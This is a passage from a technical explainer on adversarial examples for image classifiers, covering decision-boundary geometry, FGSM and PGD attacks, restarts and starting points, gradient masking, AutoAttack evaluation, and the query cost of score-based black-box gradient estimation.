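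Paiton and colleagues more recently measured the shape of the boundary, not failure rates in noise, so their results test the half-space model only indirectly. Near natural images, the boundaries of ordinary networks tended to have negative average curvature, meaning they bend away from the image. If this continues further out, random perturbations will cause errors less often than the model predicts from r.

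The many short routes to the boundary they found suggest the opposite error. Even along the tenth of their mutually perpendicular directions, a perturbation of length 0.25 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to about 10 per cent. But extra routes barely help a random search with a small perturbation budget. In the linear example, fifty flat boundaries at distance r would multiply the failure rate by at most fifty, raising it from 2 × 10⁻¹⁹⁴ to no more than 10⁻¹⁹².

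An even more generous assumption is that the boundary surrounds the image within a 50-dimensional subspace, so that every direction in that subspace leads to a failure at distance r. The failure rate at R = 2r would be only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. Such failures become easy to find only if the search is confined to the right subspace.

### Why a nearby failure can be hard to hit

If we expand a set of failures by adding every point within some distance of it, normal noise becomes more likely to hit the set. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among sets that noise initially hits with the same probability μ below one half, this probability grows least for a half-space. Roughly speaking, a half-space has the smallest surface for its probability, just as a circle has the shortest perimeter for its area.

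Ford and colleagues used a consequence of this: for any classifier, the median distance from a noisy image to its nearest failure is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). If the failure rate μ is 1 per cent at σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy images lie within 0.23 of a failure, whatever the shape of the decision boundary. They estimated this distance for five networks by running PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, and all five were near the bound. Rearranging the failures without changing the failure rate in noise could therefore hardly have moved them further from typical noisy images.

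The inequality applies to the distance from noisy images to the nearest failure, and the original image can be much further away. For example, if a classifier fails only on the longest 1 per cent of noise vectors, with σ = 0.1 and d = 3,072, the original image is 5.7 from the nearest failure instead of 0.23, while a typical noisy image is only 0.16 from one.

The inequality also doesn't work in reverse, because having a failure nearby doesn't mean random sampling will find it. If a classifier failed only at isolated points on a fine grid, every image would have a failure close by, but random draws would have zero probability of hitting one.

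Even when the boundary is perfectly flat, it is much easier to learn that a nearby failure exists than to find it. At a 1 per cent failure rate, about 10,000 random trials measure the rate μ to within 10 per cent. Under the half-space model, an error of that size changes the calculated distance to the boundary, r, by less than 2 per cent. A tester can therefore learn that some perturbation of length 0.23 fools the model, while the failures found in those trials all have lengths near 5.5. Shrinking one of these perturbations towards the original image doesn't help much, because in the linear example it typically reaches the boundary at a length of about 21r.

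A tester can find the direction by averaging many of these failures. Each one points slightly towards the boundary, so the parts along w add up while the rest largely cancel. Ford and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.05, where typical noise has length 2.8. The average of many random failures was misclassified at a distance of 0.33 from the original, compared with 0.12 for the failure that PGD found. In the linear example with a 1 per cent failure rate, averaging 1,000 failures raises the alignment from about 0.05 to 0.84, but collecting that many failures takes 100,000 trials.

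## How much does a gradient save, and why restart the search?

Averaging random failures can reveal the gradient's direction, but only after many thousands of trials. Backpropagation computes it exactly, using one ordinary query (a forward pass) and one backward pass. The backward pass usually takes as much compute as one or two more forward passes.

In the linear example, with R = 2r, a step of length 2r along w raises the loss from −r to r, and the model fails. One more forward pass confirms the failure, for a total of three passes instead of about 5 × 10¹⁹³ random trials.

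The saving shrinks as the budget grows, and at R = 55r the same three passes replace only six trials. An approximate direction is enough: at R = 2r, any direction within 60 degrees of w works. This helps searchers who can only estimate the gradient from output scores.

### Which way to step

A small perturbation δ changes the loss by about g·δ, where g is the gradient. The best δ makes this product as large as the budget allows, so it depends on the norm. Under an l2 limit R, the best choice points straight along the gradient:

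δ = R g/‖g‖₂, which raises the loss by about R‖g‖₂.

Under an l-infinity limit ε, every input value has its own allowance, and using one value's allowance takes nothing from the others. The best choice therefore moves every value by the full ε, up where the gradient entry is positive and down where it is negative:

δ = ε sign(g), which raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₁.

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. Goodfellow and colleagues named this step the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one forward and one backward pass, plus a forward pass to check the result.

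Suppose that r = 1 in the linear example and that w points in a random direction. The sign step then reaches the boundary when each value moves by about 6 brightness levels out of 255. A step along the gradient itself needs an l-infinity budget of about 17 levels, because its largest entry is nearly four times the typical one and hits the limit first. Using the sign step under an l2 limit is a smaller mistake. The sign vector has an alignment of about 0.8 with the gradient, so it still succeeds under an l2 limit of 2r.

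### When one step is enough

For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation the l-infinity limit allows. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, where it raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent at ε = 0.25.

FGSM also works on many deep networks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. One FGSM step with ε = 0.3 cut its accuracy from 99.2 to 6.4 per cent.

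A longer step does not always cause more errors. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the error rate on ImageNet stayed at around 63 to 69 per cent for ε from 2 to 32 brightness levels. On a linear model, a step sixteen times as long would cross many more boundaries, so the gradient at the original image is evidently a poor guide that far away.

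There is a proof that one step suffices for networks with random weights. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied functions of the form

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ cᵢ ψ(vᵢ·x),

where the sign of f is the predicted class. The k vectors vᵢ have random normal entries and a length of about 1, each cᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and ψ is a fixed nonlinear function. The input has length √d.

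With high probability, the output and the length of the gradient are both of order 1. The main part of the proof shows that the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. Within that range f is nearly linear, so a step of constant length along or against the gradient flips the sign of f. Relative to the input, the perturbation is of order 1/√d, which is 1.8 per cent when d = 3,072. By the √d rule, a step in a random direction would have to be about as long as the input, and the linear approximation fails before that.

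If ψ is smooth, the result requires only that the width k exceed a constant and grow more slowly than exponentially in d. For the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, k must be at least of order d(ln d)² and below roughly exp(d^0.24). Daniely and Schacham had already covered ReLU networks much narrower than d, using many steps. In 2021, that left widths close to d and exponential widths open. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended the single-step result to more choices of ψ, in the limit where width and dimension both grow.

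These theorems don't directly apply to trained networks, whose weights are far from random. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear on each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a line in the FGSM direction tends to cross these regions more densely than a line in a random direction. This contradicts the simplest form of the linear explanation, though the loss can still rise steadily across many slightly different linear pieces.

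Training can also reduce a network's weakness to single-step attacks. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples, its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Mądry and colleagues later showed that such networks still fail when the attack takes several steps.

### Taking several steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes. Despite its name, it climbs the loss:

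1. Start at a random point within the budget.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass to get the gradient at the current point.
3. Take a short step, along the sign of the gradient for an l-infinity limit or along the gradient itself for l2.
4. Bring the result back within the budget. For l-infinity, clip each value's total change to ±ε. For l2, shrink the perturbation to length R if it is longer. Clip pixel values to the range 0 to 1.
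5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the steps run out.

A run of K steps takes K forward and K backward passes, and N restarts multiply this by N. Mądry and colleagues ran several versions of this attack against an MNIST network they had trained on PGD examples. They reported its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack. The measured accuracy is an upper limit on the share of images that are safe from any attack, since a better attack may lower it.

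| Attack, ε = 0.3 | Gradients per image, at most | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

On their CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of 8 brightness levels, most of the drop in accuracy came from the first gradient. FGSM, which uses only one, lowered accuracy from 87.3 to 56.1 per cent, and 20 PGD steps lowered it to 45.8 per cent.

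The step size also matters. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that PGD with a fixed step soon stops improving, so extra iterations mostly achieve little. Their alternative, APGD, starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, APGD halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. It beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks. On average, APGD lowered robust accuracy to 54.0 per cent, only slightly below the 54.8 per cent under the strongest fixed-step version.

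### What restarts add

In the linear example, restarting is pointless because PGD reaches the same highest point from any start. A deep network's loss has many peaks, and the starting point determines which one PGD reaches. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The peaks they found were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, yet the loss at those peaks was very similar, with no outliers.

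A restart is therefore unlikely to find a much higher peak, so it should help most on images where the typical peak falls just short of changing the label.

If each run on an image succeeds independently with probability q, at least one of N runs succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

At least one of twenty runs succeeds 88 per cent of the time when q = 0.1, but only 18 per cent when q = 0.01.

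The MNIST results show how much q varies between images. One run of 40 steps fooled the network on 5.7 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. If q were 0.057 for every image, 20 runs would have cut accuracy to about 31 per cent. Measured accuracy was 90.4 per cent, so most images must have a q at or near zero, and the first run had already fooled the network on many of those with a high q.

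For example, suppose that among 1,000 images 500 have q = 0.95, 50 have q = 0.1, 50 have q = 0.001, and the remaining 400 have no adversarial examples. On average the first run fools the model on 480 images, the second on 28 more, the tenth on 2 more and the hundredth on 0.05. By then the curve looks flat, but the runs have still missed about 45 of the images with q = 0.001, and a tester who stops there will count them as safe.

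Many restarts can still change a reported result. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a robust accuracy of 57.4 per cent for a CIFAR-10 network. A single run of 100 steps lowered it only to 57.2, while an outside tester using 1,000 restarts of 100 steps got 52.9. He tested only 1,000 images, so sampling error accounts for some of the difference, but probably not all.

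### Choosing better starting points

Uniformly random starts are far apart as images but have nearly identical effects on the network, because each one is almost perpendicular to the gradient of every class score and so hardly changes the scores. *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) introduces output diversified sampling (ODS), which spreads the starts out in the space of scores instead. For each restart, ODS draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class and forms the weighted sum of the class scores. It then takes two gradient steps that increase this sum, and PGD continues from there.

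On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the score vectors of two starts was 6.41 with ODS and 0.38 with uniform starts. Replacing the two ODS steps with ordinary PGD steps gave only 0.43, so the spread comes from ODS's random weights, not the extra computation.

Tashiro and colleagues ran PGD for two fewer steps when they used ODS, to make up for the two steps ODS adds. With 20 restarts, ODS lowered robust accuracy from 46.06 to 44.45 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 43.5 to 42.3 per cent on ImageNet, but only from 90.31 to 90.21 per cent on MNIST. Tashiro and colleagues suspect that ODS helps more when the network is less linear. The CIFAR-10 attack used at most 400 gradients per image and did slightly better than an earlier, carefully tuned PGD attack, which reached 44.51 per cent with 180,000.

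*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that uses earlier successes to guide later restarts. It uses ODS for the first restart and keeps the class weights behind each success. For each class, the sign of the summed weights indicates whether raising or lowering its score tended to help. In later restarts, the attack draws a random weight for the correct class, usually with the sign that tended to help. It sets the weight of one other, randomly chosen class to 0.8 or −0.8 to match that class's sign, and draws the rest at random as before.

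Before each restart, the attack also ranks the images by loss and drops those furthest from failing. It drops none at first and up to 97 per cent by the end, and the remaining images get more steps. This makes sense for finding as many failures as possible in a collection, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether one particular image is safe.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on nearly 50 defended networks. Their method measured lower robust accuracy on every network, though by only 0.1 percentage points on average. Its main benefit was speed, as it needed 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes.

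Learned directions contributed little on most networks. In a separate test with equal compute on 11 networks, they lowered robust accuracy by 0.10 to 0.18 points more than ODS did on seven, and by 0.4 to 2.5 points more on the other four. Reversing the learned directions made the attack worse than ODS on all 11, so the directions carry some information. But on the Feature Scatter network, uniform starts left 53.0 per cent accuracy, ODS alone left 38.6 and learned directions left 37.9, so almost all of the improvement there came from spreading the starts across the scores.

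### When gradients mislead

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients give a search no useful direction even though failures are close by. This can happen in the linear example if both class scores are multiplied by 1,000. The boundary, the distance r and the direction w stay the same, but the model's confidence in its answers becomes extreme.

Most PGD attacks maximise the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. Once the correct score leads by more than about 104, the other class's probability rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. The cross-entropy gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point. The difference between the two scores still has a gradient along w.

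Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Its gradients were zero in almost every entry, and PGD had little effect. Dividing the scores by a constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged, made the same attack far more successful. They proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. It divides the gap between the correct score and the best wrong score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores.

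Better arithmetic doesn't fix every case. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) compared PGD with an attack that does not follow the loss gradient. Within any one linear region of a ReLU network, the failure nearest the original input can be found by solving a standard optimisation problem. The attack starts from a known failure, picks random points nearby, solves this problem for the region around each one, and keeps the failure closest to the original input.

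In one test, an MNIST network trained against l-infinity perturbations was attacked with an l2 budget of 2.0. Its accuracy was 81.2 per cent under PGD with a single start and 53.6 per cent with 10,000 restarts, which used up to 400,000 gradients per image. The region-by-region search lowered it to 3.2 per cent.

So the similar peak heights that Mądry and colleagues observed do not show that PGD finds the worst perturbation, and they had already acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. Such MNIST networks seem to learn to round pixel values, which would explain why PGD struggled, since a rounded value has almost no gradient unless the original pixel value is near the rounding threshold.

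The gap was much smaller on a large CIFAR-10 network trained in the same way, where PGD with 1,000 restarts came within three percentage points of the region-by-region search at every budget. That search is also slow. It took 150 hours on one graphics processor for 500 images on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, while PGD with 10,000 restarts took 18 hours for each budget.

The starting point can help an attack get around masking. The table shows results from Liu and colleagues for four CIFAR-10 defences. TRADES is a form of adversarial training, and the other three are defences whose accuracy fell below the published figures under stronger attacks. PGD and ODS each ran for 100 iterations per image.

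| Defence | Accuracy its authors reported | PGD, uniform starts | PGD, ODS starts | AutoAttack | Adaptive Auto Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.4% | 54.0% | 53.3% | 53.1% | 53.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 60.6% | 54.6% | 42.9% | 36.6% | 36.3% |
| Interpolation | 68.7% | 66.7% | 49.4% | 36.5% | 36.2% |
| Regularization | 77.7% | 52.8% | 19.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |

The choice of attack changes the result by about one point on TRADES, but on Regularization the network seems to resist half of all attacks under one choice and resists almost none under another. So if accuracy changes a lot when only the starting points change, gradients may be misleading the search.

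### What evaluations use now

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is still the usual test in 2025 and 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and varied set of attacks.

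The first three attacks in the set are APGD on the cross-entropy, APGD aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, and FAB, a boundary-seeking method aimed at the same nine. Each run has 100 iterations. The fourth is the Square Attack with 5,000 queries, which uses only output scores, so it checks for gradient masking. Each FAB iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). Testing an image that survives all four attacks therefore takes about 7,800 forward and 1,900 backward passes.

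Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models. For all but one, a version of AutoAttack that uses slightly more compute gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models, the standard version gave a robust accuracy more than 10 percentage points below the reported figure.

AutoAttack also exposes networks that have learned to resist only weak attacks. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step from a random start had 43 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, and 0 per cent at 12/255.

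Researchers still use PGD for quicker comparisons, and the ranking of models can be more stable than the absolute figures. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) repeated its PGD tests with three random starts per image. The attacks succeeded more often, but the comparison between the two types of network came out the same. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that absolute figures depend heavily on how the tester configures the attack.

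No fixed set of attacks can test every defence adequately, and Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, still calls reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". It cites evidence that even TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings. It also covers defences that clean an image with a randomised generative model before classifying it. Some of these looked robust only because testers had computed the gradients through the cleaning step incorrectly, or had tested each image with a single random cleaning.

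## What does it cost to estimate a gradient from scores?

A searcher who sees only output scores cannot run backpropagation, but can still estimate slopes using finite differences. The searcher changes the image slightly, queries the model again, and divides the change in the loss by the size of the step. Each finite difference gives one number and the gradient has d components, so a complete gradient takes at least d queries, plus one for the original image. Many attacks need far less than a complete gradient.

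### One input value at a time

The most direct method changes each input value separately. Write eᵢ for the perturbation that adds 1 to value i and leaves the others alone. The one-sided difference

(L(x + heᵢ) − L(x)) / h

estimates entry i of the gradient. All d estimates share the query at x, so the total is d + 1 queries. The symmetric difference,

(L(x + heᵢ) − L(x − heᵢ)) / 2h,

takes 2d queries, but its error on a curved loss shrinks in proportion to h² instead of h. In the linear example both formulas are exact, and 3,073 queries recover w completely.

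In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated that estimating one gradient by symmetric differences would take 536,406 queries for the ImageNet network Inception-v3, whose input images are 299 by 299 pixels. An attack may need hundreds of gradients, so their method estimates only part of the gradient at each step. It picks 128 input values at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, adjusts those values, and picks again.

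Most services return probabilities, and a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all of the probability, so small changes to the image barely affect the output. Chen and colleagues therefore used the logarithms of the probabilities in their loss function. The network computes each probability by exponentiating a score and dividing by a total that all classes share, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two scores.

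On CIFAR-10, their attack found a failure for each of 200 test images. The perturbations had a mean l2 norm of 0.20, compared with 0.18 for a strong white-box attack. The estimated slopes were therefore good enough, and the main disadvantage was the number of queries.

### Random directions

If a searcher can make only a fraction of d queries, how much of the gradient it finds by testing single input values depends on which values it happens to test. Suppose a classifier with 3,072 inputs depends on just one of them. Testing a hundred randomly chosen inputs finds the whole gradient 3 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise. Directions that change all the values at once avoid this problem if their distribution stays the same under every rotation, because they do equally well for every gradient of a given length. Normally distributed directions have this property, while *First-Order Information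 from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (2026) notes that randomly signed single-value changes do not.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) uses random directions in this way. Its estimator comes from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of optimisation methods that try to raise the average loss over random points around the current one. If the points are drawn by adding normal noise of standard deviation σ to the current point x, the gradient of this average is the mean of L(x + σu)u/σ, where u is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. The searcher can estimate that mean by sampling u.

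Used one query at a time, this formula is very noisy. In the linear example at x₀, a single sample equals

(w·u)u − (r/σ)u.

The first term averages to w. The second averages to zero, but with r = 1 and σ = 0.001 it is typically a thousand times as long. Ilyas and colleagues remove it by querying in opposite pairs:

ĝ = (1/q) Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ / 2σ.

The constant −r cancels in each pair, leaving (w·uᵢ)uᵢ. Opposite pairs therefore remove most of the noise here, although they were almost useless for counting rare failures. On a curved loss they also cancel the leading curvature term, which is the same at both points in a pair.

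Subtracting L(x) from the loss at each query also removes the constant term, and it takes q + 1 queries for q directions, where pairs take 2q. When the loss is nearly linear, this one-sided method can try almost twice as many directions with the same number of queries. Pairs are worth the extra queries when the loss curves enough to affect the estimate.

Another estimator, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), is nearly the same. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes a version in which each entry of the direction is +1 or −1 at random, and the attack averages the estimates from a batch of opposite pairs. SPSA divides by each entry of the direction instead of multiplying by it. With normally distributed entries, the estimates would vary wildly because some entries are close to zero, but dividing by ±1 is the same as multiplying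 by it. The paper also reports trying NES and the single-value method of Chen and colleagues, and suggests that the choice between such methods matters relatively little.

### How far to step when measuring

A long step measures the slope of a chord across a curved loss, not the slope at the image. A short step changes the loss so little that rounding errors swamp the difference. Suppose each loss value has a rounding error of up to η, and the third derivative along the direction is at most M. The error of a symmetric difference is then at most

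Mσ²/6 + η/σ,

which is smallest at σ = (3η/M)^(1/3). If a service rounds its scores a thousand times more coarsely, the best step is ten times longer and the error bound a hundred times larger.

Rounding affects gradient estimates less when they use random directions than when they use single-value changes. In the linear example with r = 1 and equal weights, a symmetric change to one value with h = 0.0001, the step that Chen and colleagues used, alters the loss by 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. A rounding error of 10⁻⁷, typical of 32-bit arithmetic, is about 3 per cent of that. Changing all 3,072 values by the same amount in random directions typically alters the loss 55 times as much, so the same rounding error is a smaller share of the change.

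Ilyas and colleagues used σ = 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step. On an Inception-v3 image, this gives each random perturbation a total length of about 0.52. Chen and colleagues' white-box attack on the same type of network changed the label with perturbations averaging only 0.37 in length. The random perturbation is longer but changes the loss little, because it is almost perpendicular to the gradient. If a service accepts only 8-bit images, rounding would erase about 95 per cent of the individual changes, and the searcher would have to use a larger σ.

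A larger σ can also help where backpropagation fails. If a network rounds its inputs, its exact gradient is zero almost everywhere, but steps long enough to cross the rounding thresholds still change the output.

### How well an estimate points

The quality of an estimate depends mainly on its alignment with the true gradient g. Take q directions u₁ to u_q, each of length 1 and all perpendicular to one another. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (2021) constructs them by drawing random vectors in turn and removing from each the parts that lie along earlier ones. With an accurate slope g·uᵢ for each direction, the estimate is

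ĝ = (g·u₁)u₁ + … + (g·u_q)u_q.

This is the part of g that lies in the space spanned by the q directions. The rest of g is perpendicular to it, so g·ĝ = ‖ĝ‖², and the alignment is

g·ĝ / (‖g‖ ‖ĝ‖) = ‖ĝ‖ / ‖g‖.

By Pythagoras's theorem, the square of this ratio is the sum of the squared alignments of the q separate directions. Each squared alignment averages 1/d, as it does for any random direction, so the sum averages q/d. The typical alignment is therefore √(q/d).

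Independent normal directions overlap slightly, which makes the estimate a little worse. Scale g to length 1, so that each slope aᵢ = g·uᵢ is a standard normal number. The part of the estimate along g is the average of the aᵢ², or about 1. The perpendicular part is an average of q unrelated vectors, each with a mean squared length of d − 1, so its own squared length is about (d − 1)/q. The alignment is then

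1 / √(1 + (d − 1)/q), or about √(q/(q + d)).

The perpendicular part is pure error. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) derives the same variance, (d − 1)‖g‖², for an estimate from one random direction. This variance comes from leaving the other d − 1 directions unmeasured, so measuring the slope along the chosen direction more accurately does not reduce it.

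A 224 by 224 colour image has d = 150,528. With q = 100, both formulas give an alignment of 0.026, so the estimate is 88.5 degrees from the gradient. Its error is 39 times as long as the gradient. The estimate still points uphill, and it is ten times better aligned with the gradient than a single random direction.

The two formulas differ noticeably only when q is a sizeable fraction of d. With q = d, perpendicular directions recover the gradient exactly, while averaging over directions drawn from a normal distribution gives an alignment of only 0.71. Solving a least-squares problem from the same q measured slopes, instead of averaging, corrects for the overlaps between directions and raises the alignment to √(q/d).

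### How many directions an attack needs

In the linear example, a perturbation of length R along ĝ succeeds if its alignment exceeds r/R. Setting √(q/d) equal to r/R gives

q = d(r/R)².

With d = 3,072 and R = 2r, the estimate needs 768 directions. One-sided differences take 768 queries for the slopes, one for the original image and one to check the result, for a total of 770. With independent normal directions and simple averaging, the estimate needs about 1,024 directions.

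The alignment varies slightly from one random set of directions to another, so the 768 directions are enough about half the time, and 850 are enough about 99 per cent of the time.

| Length R | Perpendicular directions | Independent normal directions | Average trials, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2r | 768 | 1,024 | 5 × 10¹⁹³ |
| 5r | 123 | 128 | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| 10r | 31 | 31 | 72 million |
| 23.8r | 5 | 5 | 100 |

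The number of trials that random sampling needs also depends on d(r/R)², but it grows exponentially with that quantity, because the failure rate is roughly exp(−d(r/R)²/2), multiplied by smaller factors. Random sampling has to find all the required alignment in a single draw, whereas a search that sees scores can build it up over many queries. Each query shows whether its direction leads towards the boundary or away from it, and how steeply, so each new direction adds about 1/d to the squared alignment.

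Most of the benefit comes from knowing the sign of each slope. *QEBA* (2020) shows that keeping only the signs multiplies the expected alignment by a constant below 1, which is at least 2/π if the steps are short. Label-only attacks rely on this.

Without prior knowledge of w, no method that uses only scores can do much better on the linear example. After q slope measurements, the searcher knows the part of w in the q measured directions but nothing about the orientation of the rest. Choosing each direction based on earlier measurements doesn't help, because the rest is still equally likely to point in any unexplored direction. A searcher with prior knowledge can beat this limit. For example, *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) biases the random directions towards the gradient of a surrogate model.

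A typical l-infinity budget requires more directions. Suppose r = 1 and w points in a random direction. An exact sign step then needs about 6 brightness levels per value. With estimated signs, the required budget is inversely proportional to the alignment. A hundred directions give an alignment of 0.18, which requires about 32 levels. Staying within the common limit of 8 levels takes about 1,600 directions, or half of d.

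The searcher can move before making all the measurements. On a linear model, many steps based on a few Gaussian directions each add up to the same result as one step based on all of them. On a curved loss, several short steps are better because the searcher measures the slope again at each new point. Ilyas and colleagues used 25 pairs of opposite directions per step, which for Inception-v3 gives an alignment of about 0.01 with the gradient. Their median attack took 231 steps, or 5,775 directions. If the gradient had stayed the same, the combined alignment would have been about 0.15.

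### What the theory guarantees

Optimisation theory gives bounds on the total number of queries when the gradient changes during the search. Most of its results are about minimising a convex, or bowl-shaped, function. An attack maximises the loss, so the equivalent shape is a dome. Let G be the largest gradient length within the budget R, and let ε be the acceptable shortfall from the best possible loss, as a fraction of RG. A gradient method needs on the order of 1/ε² steps.

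*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2014) analyses methods that estimate each gradient from two function values, one at the current point and one a short random step away. After k steps in d dimensions, the error is of order √(d/k), compared with √(1/k) for exact gradients. Reaching accuracy ε therefore takes on the order of d/ε² steps, d times as many as with exact gradients. Earlier analyses had only guaranteed reaching it in on the order of d²/ε² steps.

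Averaging m directions per step reduces the number of steps to about (1 + d/m)/ε². The total number of directions is m times this, or (m + d)/ε², which hardly changes as long as m is well below d. A searcher can therefore choose a small or medium batch without wasting many queries. *Zeroth order optimization with orthogonal random directions* (Kozak, Molinari and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar trade-off for perpendicular directions. Its method takes m + 1 queries per step, but the longest safe step shrinks by a factor of d/m.

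Duchi and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on the factor of d in general. Their proof assumes noisy function values, where each pair depends on a fresh random sample. If the algorithm can evaluate the function only once per sample, the noise no longer cancels and the number of evaluations required rises to d²/ε² for general convex functions.

An ordinary classifier has no such noise, since it returns the same scores every time. Exact values carry more information than noisy ones, and it remained unclear whether the factor of d was still unavoidable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, a paper from July, largely settled this. They proved that any algorithm, including one that adapts to earlier answers and makes random choices, needs at least on the order of

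d · min(d, 1/ε²)

queries in the worst case, divided by a logarithmic factor. Existing algorithms match this apart from logarithms. For CIFAR-10 images and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms, a gradient method needs about 100 steps and a score-based one about 307,000 queries. Once ε falls below 1/√d, or 0.018, the bound stops growing at about d², or 9.4 million.

The hard cases in the proof are functions that return the largest of k hidden linear functions. To get close to the minimum, the algorithm must find a direction well aligned with the sum of the k hidden gradients. This sum has a squared length of about k, and each answer adds at most about (log k)/d to the squared length of the part the algorithm has recovered. Similarly, each direction in the linear example added 1/d to the squared alignment.

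These bounds apply to average results or to results that hold at least half the time. Ye (2026), in *High-Probability Last-Iterate Guarantees for Two-Point Gaussian Zeroth-Order Stochastic Gradient Descent*, considers the chance that a single run goes badly. A random direction can be almost perpendicular to the gradient, so no single step is sure to make progress. By adding up progress over many steps, Ye shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error after T opposite pairs is of order d/T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, whereas converting an average guarantee in the usual way would multiply it by 1/δ, or 100 for a 1 per cent risk.

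Neural networks violate the assumptions behind these guarantees. The theorems of Duchi, Zhang and Ye require convexity, and Ye's also requires strong convexity, meaning that the function curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. A network's loss has many separate peaks, as repeated PGD runs show, and a search can stop at one that is too low to change the label. Kozak and colleagues also cover some non-convex functions, but only those whose gradient stays large until the function is close to its best value, so they have no lower peaks where a search could stop.

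Smoothness requires the gradient to change gradually, but a ReLU network's gradient jumps wherever two linear regions meet. This is less serious, because Duchi and colleagues' method handles the jumps by shifting the point at random before measuring the slope, which increases the number of steps by at most a factor of about log d.

The alignment formulas assume much less and hold for any network at a point where the gradient exists, provided the steps are short enough to measure slopes accurately. The lower bounds still apply to the worst case, since allowing non-convex functions cannot make the worst case easier. But a particular network can be much easier than the worst case. *Gradientless Descent* (Golovin, Karro and colleagues) gives conditions under which the number of queries depends mainly on how many directions affect the function, and only logarithmically on d.

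### The early attacks

These results from 2017 and 2018 show what the first score-based attacks cost in practice. All are for Inception-v3 on ImageNet.

| Attack | Goal | Perturbation | Success | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2017 | Any wrong label | No fixed limit, mean l2 norm 1.20 | 88.9% | Up to 384,000 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | One chosen wrong label | l-infinity norm up to 0.05 | 99.2% | Median 11,550 |
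| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018, seeing only the top class and its probability | One chosen wrong label | l-infinity norm up to 0.05 | 93.6% | Median 49,624 |

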